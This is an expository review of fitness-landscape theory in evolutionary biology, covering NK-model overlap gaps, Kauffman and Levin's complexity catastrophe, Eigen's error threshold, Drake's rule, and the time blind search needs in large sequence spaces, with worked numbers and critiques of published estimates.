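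As α rises, the maximum fitness stays at about 1.18 standard deviations per locus, compared with 0.56 at K = 0, but the arrangement of the best genotypes changes. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) showed that when N and K both grow, a landscape has several near-best genotypes with almost nothing in common. Chen and Tang later studied landscapes with adjacent partners, Gaussian contributions and K a fixed share of N, and asked whether a population could move between such genotypes without losing much fitness.

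Their answer is based on t, the fraction of contributions that two genotypes share. Two genotypes share a contribution if they have the same alleles at all K + 1 loci it depends on. A single mutation changes K + 1 contributions, so neighbours have t ≈ 1 − α, and no two different genotypes share a larger fraction.

Sharing helps both members of a pair to be outstanding, because a good shared contribution counts for both. But few pairs share much. For t above zero, there are roughly 2^(N(2 − α − t)) pairs, out of 2^(2N) in all. The combined fitness of a pair has a variance of 2N(1 + t), since shared contributions rise and fall together. Applying the rule for the largest of many Gaussian draws, the average fitness of the two members of the best pair is at most

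1.18 × √( (2 − α − t)(1 + t) / 2 )

per locus. Both members can be near the maximum of 1.18 only if the square root is close to 1 or above it. It is largest at t = (1 − α)/2, where it equals (3 − α)/(2√2). This is less than 1 whenever α is greater than 3 − 2√2, or about 0.172. Above that threshold, two different near-best genotypes can't share any contributions at all. Mathematicians call this an overlap gap, because the values of t between 0 and 1 are missing.

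For example, suppose each locus depends on half the others. Any two different genotypes that both exceed 88% of the maximum then have no contribution in common. A similar count shows that they differ at 15% or more of their loci if both exceed 90% of the maximum, and at 38% or more if both exceed 99%. To move from one such genotype to another while staying above 99%, a population would have to change at least 38% of its loci in a single step.

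Below the threshold, near-best genotypes may share some contributions. At α = 0.1, the bound allows t between about 0.13 and 0.77, which still excludes neighbours, for which t = 0.90. In general, setting t = 1 − α in the formula shows that two neighbours can't both exceed √(1 − α/2) of the maximum, so every genotype above that level is an isolated peak. The level is 87% of the maximum at α = 1/2, 97% at α = 0.1 and 99.7% at α = 0.01, so the isolated region at the top gets thinner as interaction weakens.

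Chen and Tang also proved that if α is small enough compared with the loss in fitness one is willing to accept, one near-best genotype can be replaced with another a segment at a time, and every intermediate stays near-best. An intermediate takes most of its contributions unchanged from one parent or the other, and only those that straddle the joins are new. Each intermediate also has a mirror image, with the parents' roles reversed, and the two together have nearly the same total fitness as the parents. Since neither can exceed the maximum, neither can fall far below it. But this path doesn't describe an adaptive walk, because each step changes a whole segment and the path isn't uphill.

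The overlap gap is a separate obstacle from the catastrophe. Walks stop near the mean fitness, far below the levels where the gap appears. The gap would matter to a population that had already reached a near-best genotype and was evolving toward another. Even then, it rules out only routes that stay at high fitness throughout, so the population could still descend and climb again.

### Is the catastrophe built into the model?

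Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999), in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, argued that the catastrophe is an inevitable consequence of the model's mathematical assumptions, not of evolution. Using analysis and simulations, they found that relaxing any one of those assumptions weakens the catastrophe. They concluded that evolution may be able to find fit genotypes even with a lot of epistasis.

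The fitness of reachable peaks need not approach the landscape's mean if fitness is the sum of the contributions instead of their average, or if the distribution of single contributions has a heavy enough tail. The number of peaks is much less sensitive to these choices. Limic and Pemantle proved that contributions with a Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no mean, give at least about as many peaks as Gaussian ones, apart from rounding in N/K. So the number of peaks can be a poor guide to whether the catastrophe occurs.

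The model also spreads influence evenly, or nearly so, among the loci. Hwang and colleagues studied an alternative, the star, in which K central loci affect every contribution. Each of the other loci affects only its own contribution, except for one that also affects those of the central loci. With K fixed, the number of peaks stops growing at 2^K as loci are added, one for each setting of the central loci. Seven central loci give 128 peaks, even in a system with a million loci.

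The star avoids the catastrophe even when K is half of N. Once the central loci are set, each outer locus can take the better of its two alleles without changing the other loci's contributions, so its contribution averages 2/3. The central loci's contributions average about 1/2. A typical peak therefore has a fitness near 0.58, and it stays there as the system grows. With adjacent partners and the same K, typical peaks fall to 0.50, so K alone doesn't decide the outcome. The number of contributions a typical mutation disturbs matters more, and it is K + 1 in the ordinary model but only one for most loci in the star.

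A defender of Kauffman can reasonably reply that some of these changes weaken the catastrophe without removing it. Suppose half of each contribution depended only on the locus's own allele, and the other half on the whole genotype. With 1,000 loci, switching one locus to its better allele raises the first half's part of fitness by about 0.00017 on average, but the same mutation redraws the second half's part, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0046. The first effect is too small relative to this random variation to guide the population uphill, so the walk stops after a few steps, as before. The problem is worse in larger systems, because the first effect shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random variation only in proportion to 1/√N.

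The defender can also point out that Kauffman and Weinberger never claimed that the catastrophe was unavoidable. They read their table as a "construction requirement", meaning that a growing system keeps high, accessible peaks if each part continues to interact with few others. On this reading, Solow and colleagues' modified models are further examples of how a large system can remain improvable. But this defence narrows the argument of 1987, in which Kauffman and Levin suggested that some biological order persists because selection can't avoid it. If large systems can escape the catastrophe by limiting how many parts each mutation disturbs, that argument works only for systems that haven't done so.

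## Can selection keep a large system at a peak once it gets there?

Kauffman and Levin described a second limit, on a population's ability to stay on a peak despite mutation. It applies even on a landscape with one smooth hill, where every walk reaches the top.

### Sharing a fixed advantage

Suppose each of N loci has a good allele and a bad one, and the genotype with every good allele reproduces e^S times as fast as the genotype with none. If all loci contribute equally, each good allele multiplies the reproduction rate by e^s, where s = S/N. Mutation switches each locus between its two alleles, in either direction, at a rate u per generation.

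Let q be the share of bad alleles at a locus. In each generation, mutation adds u(1 − q) bad alleles and repairs uq of them, while selection removes about sq(1 − q). The two forces balance when

s q(1 − q) = u(1 − 2q)

While bad alleles are rare, this simplifies to q ≈ u/s = uN/S, so their share grows in proportion to N. Mutation becomes as strong as selection at about N = S/u. As N grows further, q approaches 1/2, the value for a random genotype.

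The table uses the full equation with S = 1 and u = one in a million. The last column shows what fraction of the best genotype's advantage over an average genotype the population keeps, with fitness measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Loci | Share of bad alleles | Bad alleles per genotype | Genotypes with no bad alleles | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.9% |
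| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 | about 10^−43 | 98% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 | effectively none | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 38% | 382,000 | effectively none | 24% |
| 10,000,000 | 49% | 4.9 million | effectively none | 2.5% |

As the number of loci N grows, the population loses the best genotype long before it loses most of its fitness. The average genotype carries one bad allele at N = √(S/u), which is 1,000 loci here. At 10,000 loci, no real population would contain a perfect genotype, but the population is still close to the peak. It falls most of the way down only near N = S/u, which is a million loci.

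In Kauffman and Levin's model, the expected number of bad alleles is about uN²/S while selection is effective, so it grows as the square of N. They state, without a derivation, that it grows as the square root of N. Going from 1,000 loci to 10,000 multiplies the number by about 100, whereas a square root would multiply it by about three. They may have been thinking of the number of loci at which the average genotype has one bad allele, which is √(S/u). Their conclusion that the population leaves the optimum beyond some size is still correct.

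### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen reached a similar limit in 1971 while studying how self-copying molecules could have evolved before the first cells. In the simplest version of his model, the fitness landscape is a flat plain with a single sharp peak. The genotype at the peak, called the master sequence, reproduces σ times as fast as every other genotype.

If each letter is miscopied with probability u, a copy of N letters is perfect with probability (1 − u)^N, or about e^(−uN). The master sequence therefore makes σe^(−uN) perfect copies of itself for every copy that another genotype makes. Mutations back to the master sequence are so rare in a long genome that one can ignore them. It survives only if σe^(−uN) is greater than 1, which means

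N < ln σ / u

This limit is the error threshold. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* (Jain and Krug, 2006) shows that below it, the master sequence's share of the population is (σe^(−uN) − 1)/(σ − 1).

If the master sequence replicates ten times as fast as the others (σ = 10) and copying makes one error per 10,000 letters, the longest genome that selection can maintain is about 23,000 letters. The master sequence makes up 30% of the population at 10,000 letters, 4% at 20,000 and none above the limit, where the population drifts among sequences of equal fitness. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

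Since ln σ plays the same role as S, both models give the same maximum size, S/u. As the system grows, the population slides gradually down the smooth hill. On the sharp peak, the average genotype at 20,000 letters still differs from the master sequence at only about 57 of them, but when genomes are slightly longer, the population loses the peak completely.

### How close are real genomes to the threshold?

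Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap (2016), in *Mechanisms of viral mutation*, collected error rates for viruses, measured per letter per infected cell. The table combines their figures with Jain and Krug's for the bacterium *E. coli* and gives the maximum length for σ = 10. The first four viruses have RNA genomes, and everything else in the table has a DNA genome.

| Organism | Genome length (letters) | Errors per letter | Errors per genome | Maximum length |
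|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophage Qβ | 4,220 | 1.4 × 10^−4 | 0.59 | 16,000 |
| Poliovirus | 7,440 | 9.0 × 10^−5 | 0.67 | 26,000 |
| Influenza A virus | 13,600 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 0.34 | 92,000 |
| Mouse coronavirus | 31,400 | 3.5 × 10^−6 | 0.11 | 660,000 |
| Bacteriophage λ | 48,500 | 5.4 × 10^−7 | 0.026 | 4.3 million |
| Herpes simplex virus | 152,000 | 5.9 × 10^−8 | 0.009 | 39 million |
| *E. coli* | 4.6 million | 5.4 × 10^−10 | 0.0025 | 4.3 billion |

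The genomes of Qβ and poliovirus could be only about four times longer before reaching the threshold, while that of *E. coli* could be more than 900 times longer. But the error rates of RNA viruses are uncertain. Furuyama, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Enlarging viral mutation estimation*, note that published estimates for the same virus sometimes differ a hundredfold. The highest estimate for poliovirus is 2.2 errors per genome, almost at the threshold of 2.3. Jain and Krug's older figure for Qβ was 6.5 errors per genome, which would require the master sequence to reproduce more than 600 times as fast as its mutants. The later consensus is about a tenth of that error rate.

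Drossel reports that tripling the mutation rate kills certain RNA viruses, which would fit a population near the threshold. However, *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) points out that Eigen's model tracks each genotype's share of the population and can't describe extinction. A virus may die out simply because too few of its offspring are functional.

N in Eigen's formula should count only the letters that affect fitness. Animals pass on between about 10^−9 and 10^−8 new mutations per letter per generation, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026). For the 3.2 billion letters of the human genome, that means 3 to 32 new mutations in each copy. This would be over the limit if every letter counted, but most of these mutations have no effect on fitness. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are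 selectively maintained in yeast* gives 0.19 mutations per generation in the functional part of the fruit fly's genome, well below the threshold for σ = 10.

### Does every landscape have a threshold?

Both maximum sizes assume that the total advantage stays fixed as the system grows. If each new locus instead adds its own advantage s, the share of bad alleles stays at about u/s regardless of the number of loci. Jain and Krug note that σ would have to grow exponentially with N to keep a sharp peak at a fixed error rate. Independent loci meet this requirement because their combined advantage is e^(sN).

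A sudden collapse also requires a particular kind of epistasis, in which each further mutation does less harm than the one before. The sharp peak is the extreme case, where the first mutation does all the damage, so selection doesn't favour a genotype with one error over a genotype with a thousand. If later mutations do at least as much harm as the first, selection keeps pulling the population back towards the peak.

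Selection can also hold a population more easily on a wider peak. Jain and Krug describe short DNA sites that a regulatory protein can recognise even when several letters are wrong. The more errors the protein tolerates, the higher the mutation rate at which selection can maintain the site. If a landscape has both a high, narrow peak and a lower, broader one, the population can move to the broader peak as the mutation rate rises, before it loses both.

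### Can selection remove mutations more cheaply?

When loci affect fitness independently, mutation multiplies the population's average fitness by e^(−uN), regardless of how harmful each mutation is. One new harmful mutation per genome per generation (uN = 1) therefore lowers average fitness by 63%. Truncation selection, which eliminates every individual with more than a certain number of harmful alleles, can offset the same mutations with a much smaller loss of fitness. Suppose individuals carry 100 harmful alleles on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The worst 5% carry about 20 more than average, so removing them lowers the average by about one, enough to cancel one new mutation per individual.

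Truncation selection reduces deaths only with recombination, which keeps recreating individuals with unusually many or few bad alleles. Without recombination, the population collects at the cutoff, where any new mutation is fatal, and 63% of offspring still die. In both cases, truncation keeps the population within a fixed distance of the peak, so there is no error threshold. Few real populations face such a sharp cutoff, but competition for a limited number of places can have a similar effect.

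Recombination also protects small populations from Muller's ratchet. In a finite asexual population, the genotype with the fewest harmful alleles can disappear by chance. The next best then takes its place and can disappear too, so damage accumulates. Recombination can combine the undamaged parts of two genotypes and restore the lost one. Drossel adds that the ratchet can stop without recombination, because mutations sometimes reverse earlier damage or compensate for it.

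### Drake's rule

Kauffman and Levin kept u constant as N increased, but error rates in DNA microbes fall as genomes get longer. The geneticist John Drake found that these organisms, including DNA viruses, make about 0.003 errors per genome each time they copy it. *From Molecular Genetics to Phylodynamics* writes this rule as u ≈ 0.003/N. Substituting it into q ≈ uN/S gives

q ≈ 0.003/S

The genome length cancels, so with S = 1, about 0.3% of alleles are bad in a genome of any size, and the second limit never takes effect. RNA viruses seem to follow a similar trend, though their genomes vary less in length. Coronaviruses have the longest of these genomes, at 30,000 to 33,000 letters, and Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap note that coronaviruses are also the only known RNA viruses that proofread their copies.

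Selection can produce this pattern because an allele that makes copying less accurate does more harm when there are more important letters to damage. De Manuel and colleagues describe the geneticist Michael Lynch's theory of where this process stops. As copying gets more accurate, further improvements bring smaller benefits, until chance outweighs selection. Larger populations should reach a lower mutation rate before hitting this "drift barrier", because chance matters less in them. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the expected pattern in 14 species for mutations that add or remove letters.

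However, the yeast study estimated that the species' mutation rate is over 3,000 times its drift barrier, so something else, such as the resources needed for accurate copying, may keep the rate from falling that far. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, propose instead that genomes hold nearly as much information as selection can maintain, and that mutation rates per genome are near their upper limit. If they are right, Drake's rule is a sign that the second limit already constrains genomes.

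The figure of 0.003 also doesn't apply to all organisms. The fruit fly's 0.19 mutations per functional genome per generation is more than 100 times the figure for yeast or *E. coli*. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection at a locus even when mutation is rare. As a rough guide, selection is ineffective when a locus's advantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. If loci share a total advantage of S = 1 in a population of 10,000, selection on each becomes ineffective beyond about 10,000 loci, well below the limit of a million in the first table.

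This seems to happen in real genomes. According to *Half a Century of Controversy*, the DNA sequences that control genes are well conserved in rodents, which have relatively large populations, but decay rapidly in primates, which have small ones. Selection can therefore fail at many sites while the organism remains far fitter than a random genotype.

### Order that selection cannot remove

Kauffman and Levin inferred from the two limits that some biological order persists because selection can't remove it. They called these persistent features "ahistorical universals", and Kauffman kept the argument in *The Origins of Order* (1993). In a passage that Leitl (1997) posted online as *SCI:BIO:Kauffman in a nutshell*, Kauffman writes that much of the order in organisms "may reflect selection's failure".

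Kauffman's main example was the number of cell types. In *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, he reports that the number of stable patterns in his simulated gene networks grew as the square root of the number of genes. He predicted about 370 cell types for humans, based on 100,000 genes, and compared this with a count of about 250.

This evidence has since weakened. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the same proportion would give them about 165 cell types. In 2003, the physicists Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein also proved that the square-root rule fails in the model itself, because the average number of patterns in networks with two inputs per gene grows faster than any power of the number of genes.

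Kauffman's argument also has an internal tension. He holds that networks with few inputs per gene are orderly and can improve through small changes, while those with many inputs are chaotic and can't, because small changes disrupt them too much. So selection should be most effective on the networks whose order it supposedly can't remove. He also proposes that selection brings networks to the boundary between order and chaos, where it can't avoid the features typical of such networks. In that case, selection is partly responsible for the order, because it chose the kind of network.

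Kauffman and Levin simulated selection on networks of 50 genes, with two inputs per gene, for how closely one of a network's stable patterns matched a target. The networks improved quickly at first but always stopped well short of a perfect match. This gives the argument some support, but the argument requires networks to stay close to average, and a network can fall well short of perfect while still being far above average.

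Biologists and physicists have questioned other steps in the argument. The evolutionary biologist Frank (*Population and Quantitative Genetics of Regulatory Networks*, 1999) evolved similar networks and found that those with an intermediate number of connections performed best. If so, selection would tend to change the number of connections, and with it the kind of order a network has. Drossel doubts that real landscapes are as rugged as an uncorrelated landscape, and points out that genotypes of equal fitness may form paths along which populations can drift toward higher peaks.

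Kauffman's inference is more plausible for features that matter too little for selection to control. For example, several three-letter DNA sequences can code for the same amino acid. *Half a Century of Controversy* reports that selection influences which one is used in highly expressed genes of bacteria and yeast, which have large populations, but that in large vertebrates this depends mainly on the surrounding DNA. The vertebrate pattern therefore arose without selection building it, though not from the self-organising gene networks that Kauffman had in mind.

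## How long does blind search take in a space of many dimensions?

Low peaks and mutation pressure limit how good a system can become or remain, but an older objection is that evolution could never have found working systems at all, because there are too many possibilities to search. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. Earth holds about 10^30 bacteria, and there has been time for at most about 10^14 bacterial generations. If every bacterium had tried a new protein in every generation, they would have covered at most about 10^44 sequences, or one in 10^86.

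### The dispute over protein space

Mathematicians and biologists argued about such numbers in 1966, at a symposium at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. The engineer Murray Eden said that random mutation couldn't find useful proteins among so many possible ones unless useful ones were common or some unknown law guided the search. The mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger compared mutation to random changes in a computer program, which nearly always stop it from running. He saw no reason why a small change in a gene should make a small change in the organism, so he doubted that neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness. In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury applied the argument to a gene of 1,000 DNA letters, which has about 10^602 possible versions. Selection can't favour a gene that doesn't work yet, so chance alone would have to find the first working version.

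The biologist John Maynard Smith replied in 1970 that evolution starts from a protein that works and tries its neighbours, the proteins that differ from it by one amino acid, rather than searching the whole space. He compared this to a word game in which players change one letter at a time and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The path exists even though most four-letter strings are not words. Evolution likewise needs only a connected chain of working proteins. Maynard Smith estimated roughly that such chains require, on average, more than one neighbour of a working protein to work at least as well. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, so about one in 1,900 would have to do so.

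Blind search can be fast in a space of many dimensions because the space is enormous in volume but small in width. Any two proteins of length 100 are at most 100 substitutions apart. Suppose a direct chain connects them, and at each step only one of the 1,900 neighbours continues it. A population would need about 1,900 random mutants per step, or 190,000 for 100 steps, far fewer than the roughly 10^130 possible proteins of that length.

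Maynard Smith didn't show that such chains exist, and his reply doesn't explain how the first working protein arose. But it changed what biologists had to measure, because working proteins can be very rare in the whole space without blocking evolution, as long as they are common enough among the neighbours of other working proteins.

### How often do long jumps succeed?

If neighbouring genotypes were no guide, search would have to proceed by long jumps, which change so many loci at once that the new fitness is unrelated to the old. Kauffman and Levin compared this to moving across the Alps, where a step of one metre barely changes the altitude, but after 50 kilometres the altitude could be anything. A long jump can reach any genotype, so the search never gets stuck on a peak and only has to wait for the next improvement.

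Suppose that in each generation, one member of the population stays unchanged, the others make long jumps, and the whole population then moves to the best genotype found. If a fraction p of all genotypes is fitter than the current one, and M members jump, an improvement takes about 1/(pM) generations. On average, the new genotype lies halfway between the old one and the top of the ranking. This halves p, so the next wait is twice as long. If the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of improvements in G generations is about

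log₂ G + 1

For a single searcher that makes one jump per generation, Kauffman and Levin's formula gives log₂ G improvements after G generations. Population size therefore hardly affects that number.

The exact number is smaller, and one can derive it from the mathematics of records, such as record temperatures. If every generation makes the same number of jumps, the best genotype so far is equally likely to have appeared in any of them. The chance that it appeared in the latest, generation g, is 1/g. The expected number of improvements is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G, or about ln G + 0.58. This holds when the population is large. With one jump per generation, the starting genotype also counts as a competitor, so the chance is 1/(g + 1) and the total is about ln G − 0.42. (Counting the start as the first record brings it back to ln G + 0.58.)

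| Generations | Kauffman and Levin's rule, large population | Exact, large population | Exact, one jump per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

Kauffman and Levin's rule overestimates the number of improvements because, like their formula for the length of adaptive walks, it treats every improvement as an average one. The wait typically grows by a factor of about 2.72 with each improvement, not 2. Kauffman and Levin also put the first wait at two generations for a single searcher. Half of all searchers improve on their first jump, but the chance of still having no improvement after n jumps is 1/(n + 1), which falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

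A larger population finds better improvements. After 1,000 generations, a population of a million has made only about one more improvement than a single searcher, but its genotype is the best of a billion tried instead of the best of a thousand. This advantage shrinks as the number of loci grows. If fitness is the average of N uniform random contributions, one from each locus, finding a genotype above 0.60 takes about 4,000 random draws with 100 loci and more than 10^27 with 1,000. Long jumps therefore have their own complexity catastrophe on any landscape where averaging narrows the distribution of fitness.

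After the search finds the best genotype, that genotype still has to take over the population. *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* describes simulations of this on 500,000 random landscapes. When fitness values had an exponential distribution, the population most often reached the global peak in about seven time steps. But the chance of needing T steps fell only about as fast as 1/T², because the best genotype spreads very slowly when its closest competitor is almost as fit.

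### Kauffman and Levin's tests

Kauffman and Levin first tested their rule on their model gene networks, where fitness was the share of genes whose on or off state matched a target pattern. In each generation, they left one copy of the best network unchanged and, in the other copies, either rewired half the connections or changed a quarter of the entries in the genes' response tables. Improvements came at close to the predicted times, though slightly fewer than predicted had occurred by any given generation. Kauffman and Levin attributed the gap to runs that happened to start with a good network. Record theory predicts a gap in the same direction even without such runs.

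They also recorded the fitness that these searches reached, averaged over ten runs with 20 networks each:

| Size of network | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 genes | 0.82 | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.88 |
| 50 genes | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.448 | 0.766 |
| 100 genes | 0.612 | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.669 |

The entry of 0.448 must be an error. The population always kept its best network, so the average couldn't fall from 0.724 to 0.448 and then recover. It may be a misprint for 0.748, which would fit the rest of the row.

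The other numbers are close to what pure chance would produce. Each run tried 1,900 new networks over 100 generations. If each gene had a 50% chance of matching the target, the best of 1,900 networks would match at about 86% of 20 genes, 74% of 50 and 67% of 100. Larger networks score lower because the share of matching genes varies less by chance when there are more genes. The table therefore supports the claim that long jumps ignore the structure of the landscape, but it provides no evidence about evolution by small mutations.

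Their second test used a travelling salesman problem with 100 cities. In each generation they tried 19 random tours and kept the best tour so far. The number of improvements rose by about 0.8 for each doubling of time, compared with 1 under their rule and 0.69 under record theory. This test provides little information about the problem's landscape, because successive random tours are unrelated on any landscape.

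### Why do short steps overtake long jumps?

On a correlated landscape, a small mutation preserves most of the fitness that the population has already gained, while a long jump discards all of it. The NK model shows how much this matters. Suppose a mutant shares a fraction t of its contributions with its parent, and the parent is z standard deviations fitter than the average genotype. The mutant keeps tz of this lead on average, and its fitness varies around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − t²). When fitness follows a bell curve, the chance that the mutant is fitter than its parent is therefore the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

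z × √( (1 − t) / (1 + t) )

With 100 loci and K = 2, a single mutation leaves 97% of the contributions unchanged, and ten simultaneous mutations leave about 73%. The table gives the chance of an improvement for each kind of move.

| Parent's lead, in standard deviations | One mutation | Ten mutations | Long jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 31% | 5.6% | 0.003% |
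| 6 | 23% | 0.9% | one in a billion |

From an average genotype, all three moves are equally likely to help, but a successful long jump gains about four times as much as a successful single mutation. Long jumps are therefore better at the start. By the time the population is four standard deviations above the mean, a single mutation is about 10,000 times more likely to succeed than a long jump.

These figures are averages over all genotypes with a given fitness. A population that has been climbing has already used some of its helpful mutations, and once it reaches a peak, no single mutation helps. In Kauffman and Levin's travelling salesman runs, making a single swap of two cities at each step produced about 60 improvements quickly and then almost none. Runs with two or three swaps at once kept improving for longer. Four at once did worse than three, and completely random tours did worst.

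Kauffman and Levin concluded that a population with a mixture of small and large mutations should go through three stages. Long jumps make the first large gains, then small mutations climb the nearest hill, and then the population waits on the peak until a long jump lands somewhere higher. Real mutations can be large enough to act as long jumps. For example, deleting one DNA letter shifts the three-letter groups that a cell reads, which changes almost every amino acid after that point.

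*Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) later reproduced the last two stages on NK landscapes. Populations could change single letters or undergo inversions, which reverse a stretch of the genotype. In one run, single-letter mutations produced the early gains, up to generation 66. The population later stayed unchanged from generation 899 to generation 28,735, when an inversion moved it to a new hill and fitness began to rise again. With 50 loci and K = 20, the climb after an inversion could raise fitness by more than the first climb had.

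Kauffman and Levin saw the same pattern in the fossil record. The major groups of animals appeared early, during the Cambrian and Ordovician periods, and the smaller divisions within them came later. Kauffman and Levin suggested that large changes became less likely to succeed as animals became better adapted. The palaeontologist James Valentine had already argued that early species filled the available ways of life and left less room for new ones. Both explanations fit the order in which the groups appeared, so that order can't be used to choose between them.

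### What if selection keeps every correct letter?

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answered the objection from large numbers with a guessing game. The player must find a word of N letters from an alphabet of A letters. A player who guesses the whole word afresh each round needs A^N rounds on average. But if someone reveals after each round which letters are correct, the player can keep those and guess only the others. Wilf and Ewens compared this to selection, which keeps an improved gene for the eye when an improved gene for the liver spreads.

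After r rounds, a given letter is still wrong with probability (1 − 1/A)^r, so the expected number of wrong letters is N(1 − 1/A)^r. It falls below one after about A ln N rounds. Wilf and Ewens proved that the average number of rounds is very nearly

(ln N + 0.58) / ln( A/(A − 1) ) + 1/2

They chose N = 20,000 to represent the number of human genes. For A, they assumed a million births a year and about five new mutations per child in important DNA, which gives about 250 mutations per gene per year. If one in 10,000 is beneficial, each gene has about a one in 40 chance of improving each year, so A = 40. The number of possible words is 40^20,000, or about 10^32,041 (the paper prints 10^34,040). Their short version of the formula gives 390 rounds, and the full version gives about 414. Doubling the number of genes adds only 27 rounds.

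A round stands for one year in this example, but 414 years is not a realistic estimate. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many beneficial mutations die out by chance, and they leave out the many generations a successful one needs to spread through the population. They also let all genes improve in parallel, which works best with sex, because sex can combine improvements from different individuals. The logarithm depends on trying every unfinished gene in each round. If mutation changed one randomly chosen gene at a time, the search would need about 8 million trials, which is far more than 414 but still tiny compared with 10^32,041.

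The result depends on the assumption that every correct letter raises fitness, whatever the other letters are. This makes the fitness landscape a smooth hill, like the NK landscape at K = 0. Wilf and Ewens therefore refute the claim that a large number of possibilities is enough to make evolution slow, but they don't show that selection can favour each correct letter separately on real landscapes.

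### What if selection sees nothing until the end?

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, made nearly the opposite assumption, that selection can't act on a new function until a sequence is close enough to an ideal one. Every sequence that differs from the ideal at no more than a fraction c of its letters counts as a success, and all other sequences are equally fit. The population drifts at random across this flat region until it reaches the target.

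With DNA's four letters, the outcome depends on whether c is below 3/4. Suppose a fraction d of the letters is wrong. The next mutation hits a wrong letter with probability d and corrects it one time in three, so it brings the sequence closer to the ideal with probability d/3. It hits a correct letter, and so takes the sequence further away, with probability 1 − d. The two probabilities are equal at d = 3/4, which is also how far a random sequence usually is from any given ideal. Below 3/4, a mutation is more likely to do damage than to help, and when half the letters are wrong it is three times as likely. A population that has to get closer than 3/4 must do so against this bias, and each extra letter in the sequence multiplies the average wait.

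Chatterjee and colleagues' *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"* gives the average number of steps, partly extrapolated from shorter sequences:

| Sequence length | At most 1/3 wrong | At most 1/2 wrong | At most 3/4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^18 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10^170 | 1.3 × 10^65 | 2,666 |

A player in Wilf and Ewens's game would find all 1,000 letters of a DNA sequence in about 27 rounds, but a population on the flat landscape needs about 10^65 steps to get half of them right. Drawing complete sequences at random would reach the same goal in about 10^64 draws, so drifting from neighbour to neighbour is no faster than random guessing.

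Large populations and additional targets don't remove the problem. Chatterjee and colleagues estimated that, for a sequence of 1,000 letters and c = 1/2, 10^24 independent searches of 10^14 steps each would have less than one chance in 10^26 of success. With m targets scattered at random, the average wait is still at least e^(2(3/4 − c)²N)/m. For the same length and c, this bound stays above 10^14 steps unless there are more than about 10^40 targets.

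A slope towards the target changes the outcome, if it extends far enough. Suppose every correct letter multiplies fitness by r, in a population of P individuals. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the wait then grows no faster than the cube of the sequence's length as long as

c × (1 + r^(P−1) / 3) ≥ 1

With an advantage of 1% per letter and a population of 1,000, this holds for any c above about 0.00014. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, that threshold is less than one wrong letter. But if the slope begins only where half the letters are correct, the population first has to drift there, which again takes exponential time. The two papers therefore disagree about how far a sequence can be from the target and still be improved by selection.

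Chatterjee and colleagues argued that treating rugged landscapes as flat would not overestimate the search time, because low peaks would only slow the search further. This is doubtful when high peaks cluster, as they do in the NK model at low K. There, climbing lower peaks can bring a population closer to the highest ones, and a flat model leaves out this guidance.

### Starting again from nearby

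Chatterjee and colleagues proposed that evolution avoids the exponential wait by repeatedly starting close to the target. For example, a genome may keep producing extra copies of an existing gene that is only k mutations away from a useful new one. Most copies drift away and never reach the target, so the average wait for a single search is still exponential. But each copy has at least a (1/(4N))^k chance of acquiring k correct mutations in a row, where N is the length of the sequence. The number of copies needed for one to almost certainly succeed grows roughly as N^(k+1), which is polynomial in N, and selection isn't needed along the way.

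This works only if k is small. With 1,000 letters and k = 2, the bound is an average of 16 million attempts. At k = 5 it is 10^18, and at k = 10 it is 10^36. Chatterjee and colleagues call the process "regeneration". Its success depends on the starting point being close to the target and on something repeatedly producing that starting point. The bound leaves out population size and mutation rate, which also affect the delay for a small number of joint mutations.

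In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objected that the result is almost circular. He argued that the exponential wait comes from assuming wide flat valleys, and that regeneration works because it drops this assumption. A population on a peak near the target would also keep producing nearby sequences through ordinary point mutations. Wilke compared the paper to older arguments, such as the astronomer Fred Hoyle's remark that a tornado in a junkyard might as well assemble a Boeing 747. The intelligent-design advocate William Dembski later based a similar argument on "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible landscape. Wilke replied that evolution takes place only on biological landscapes, which tend to be much smoother than the average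 of all possible ones.

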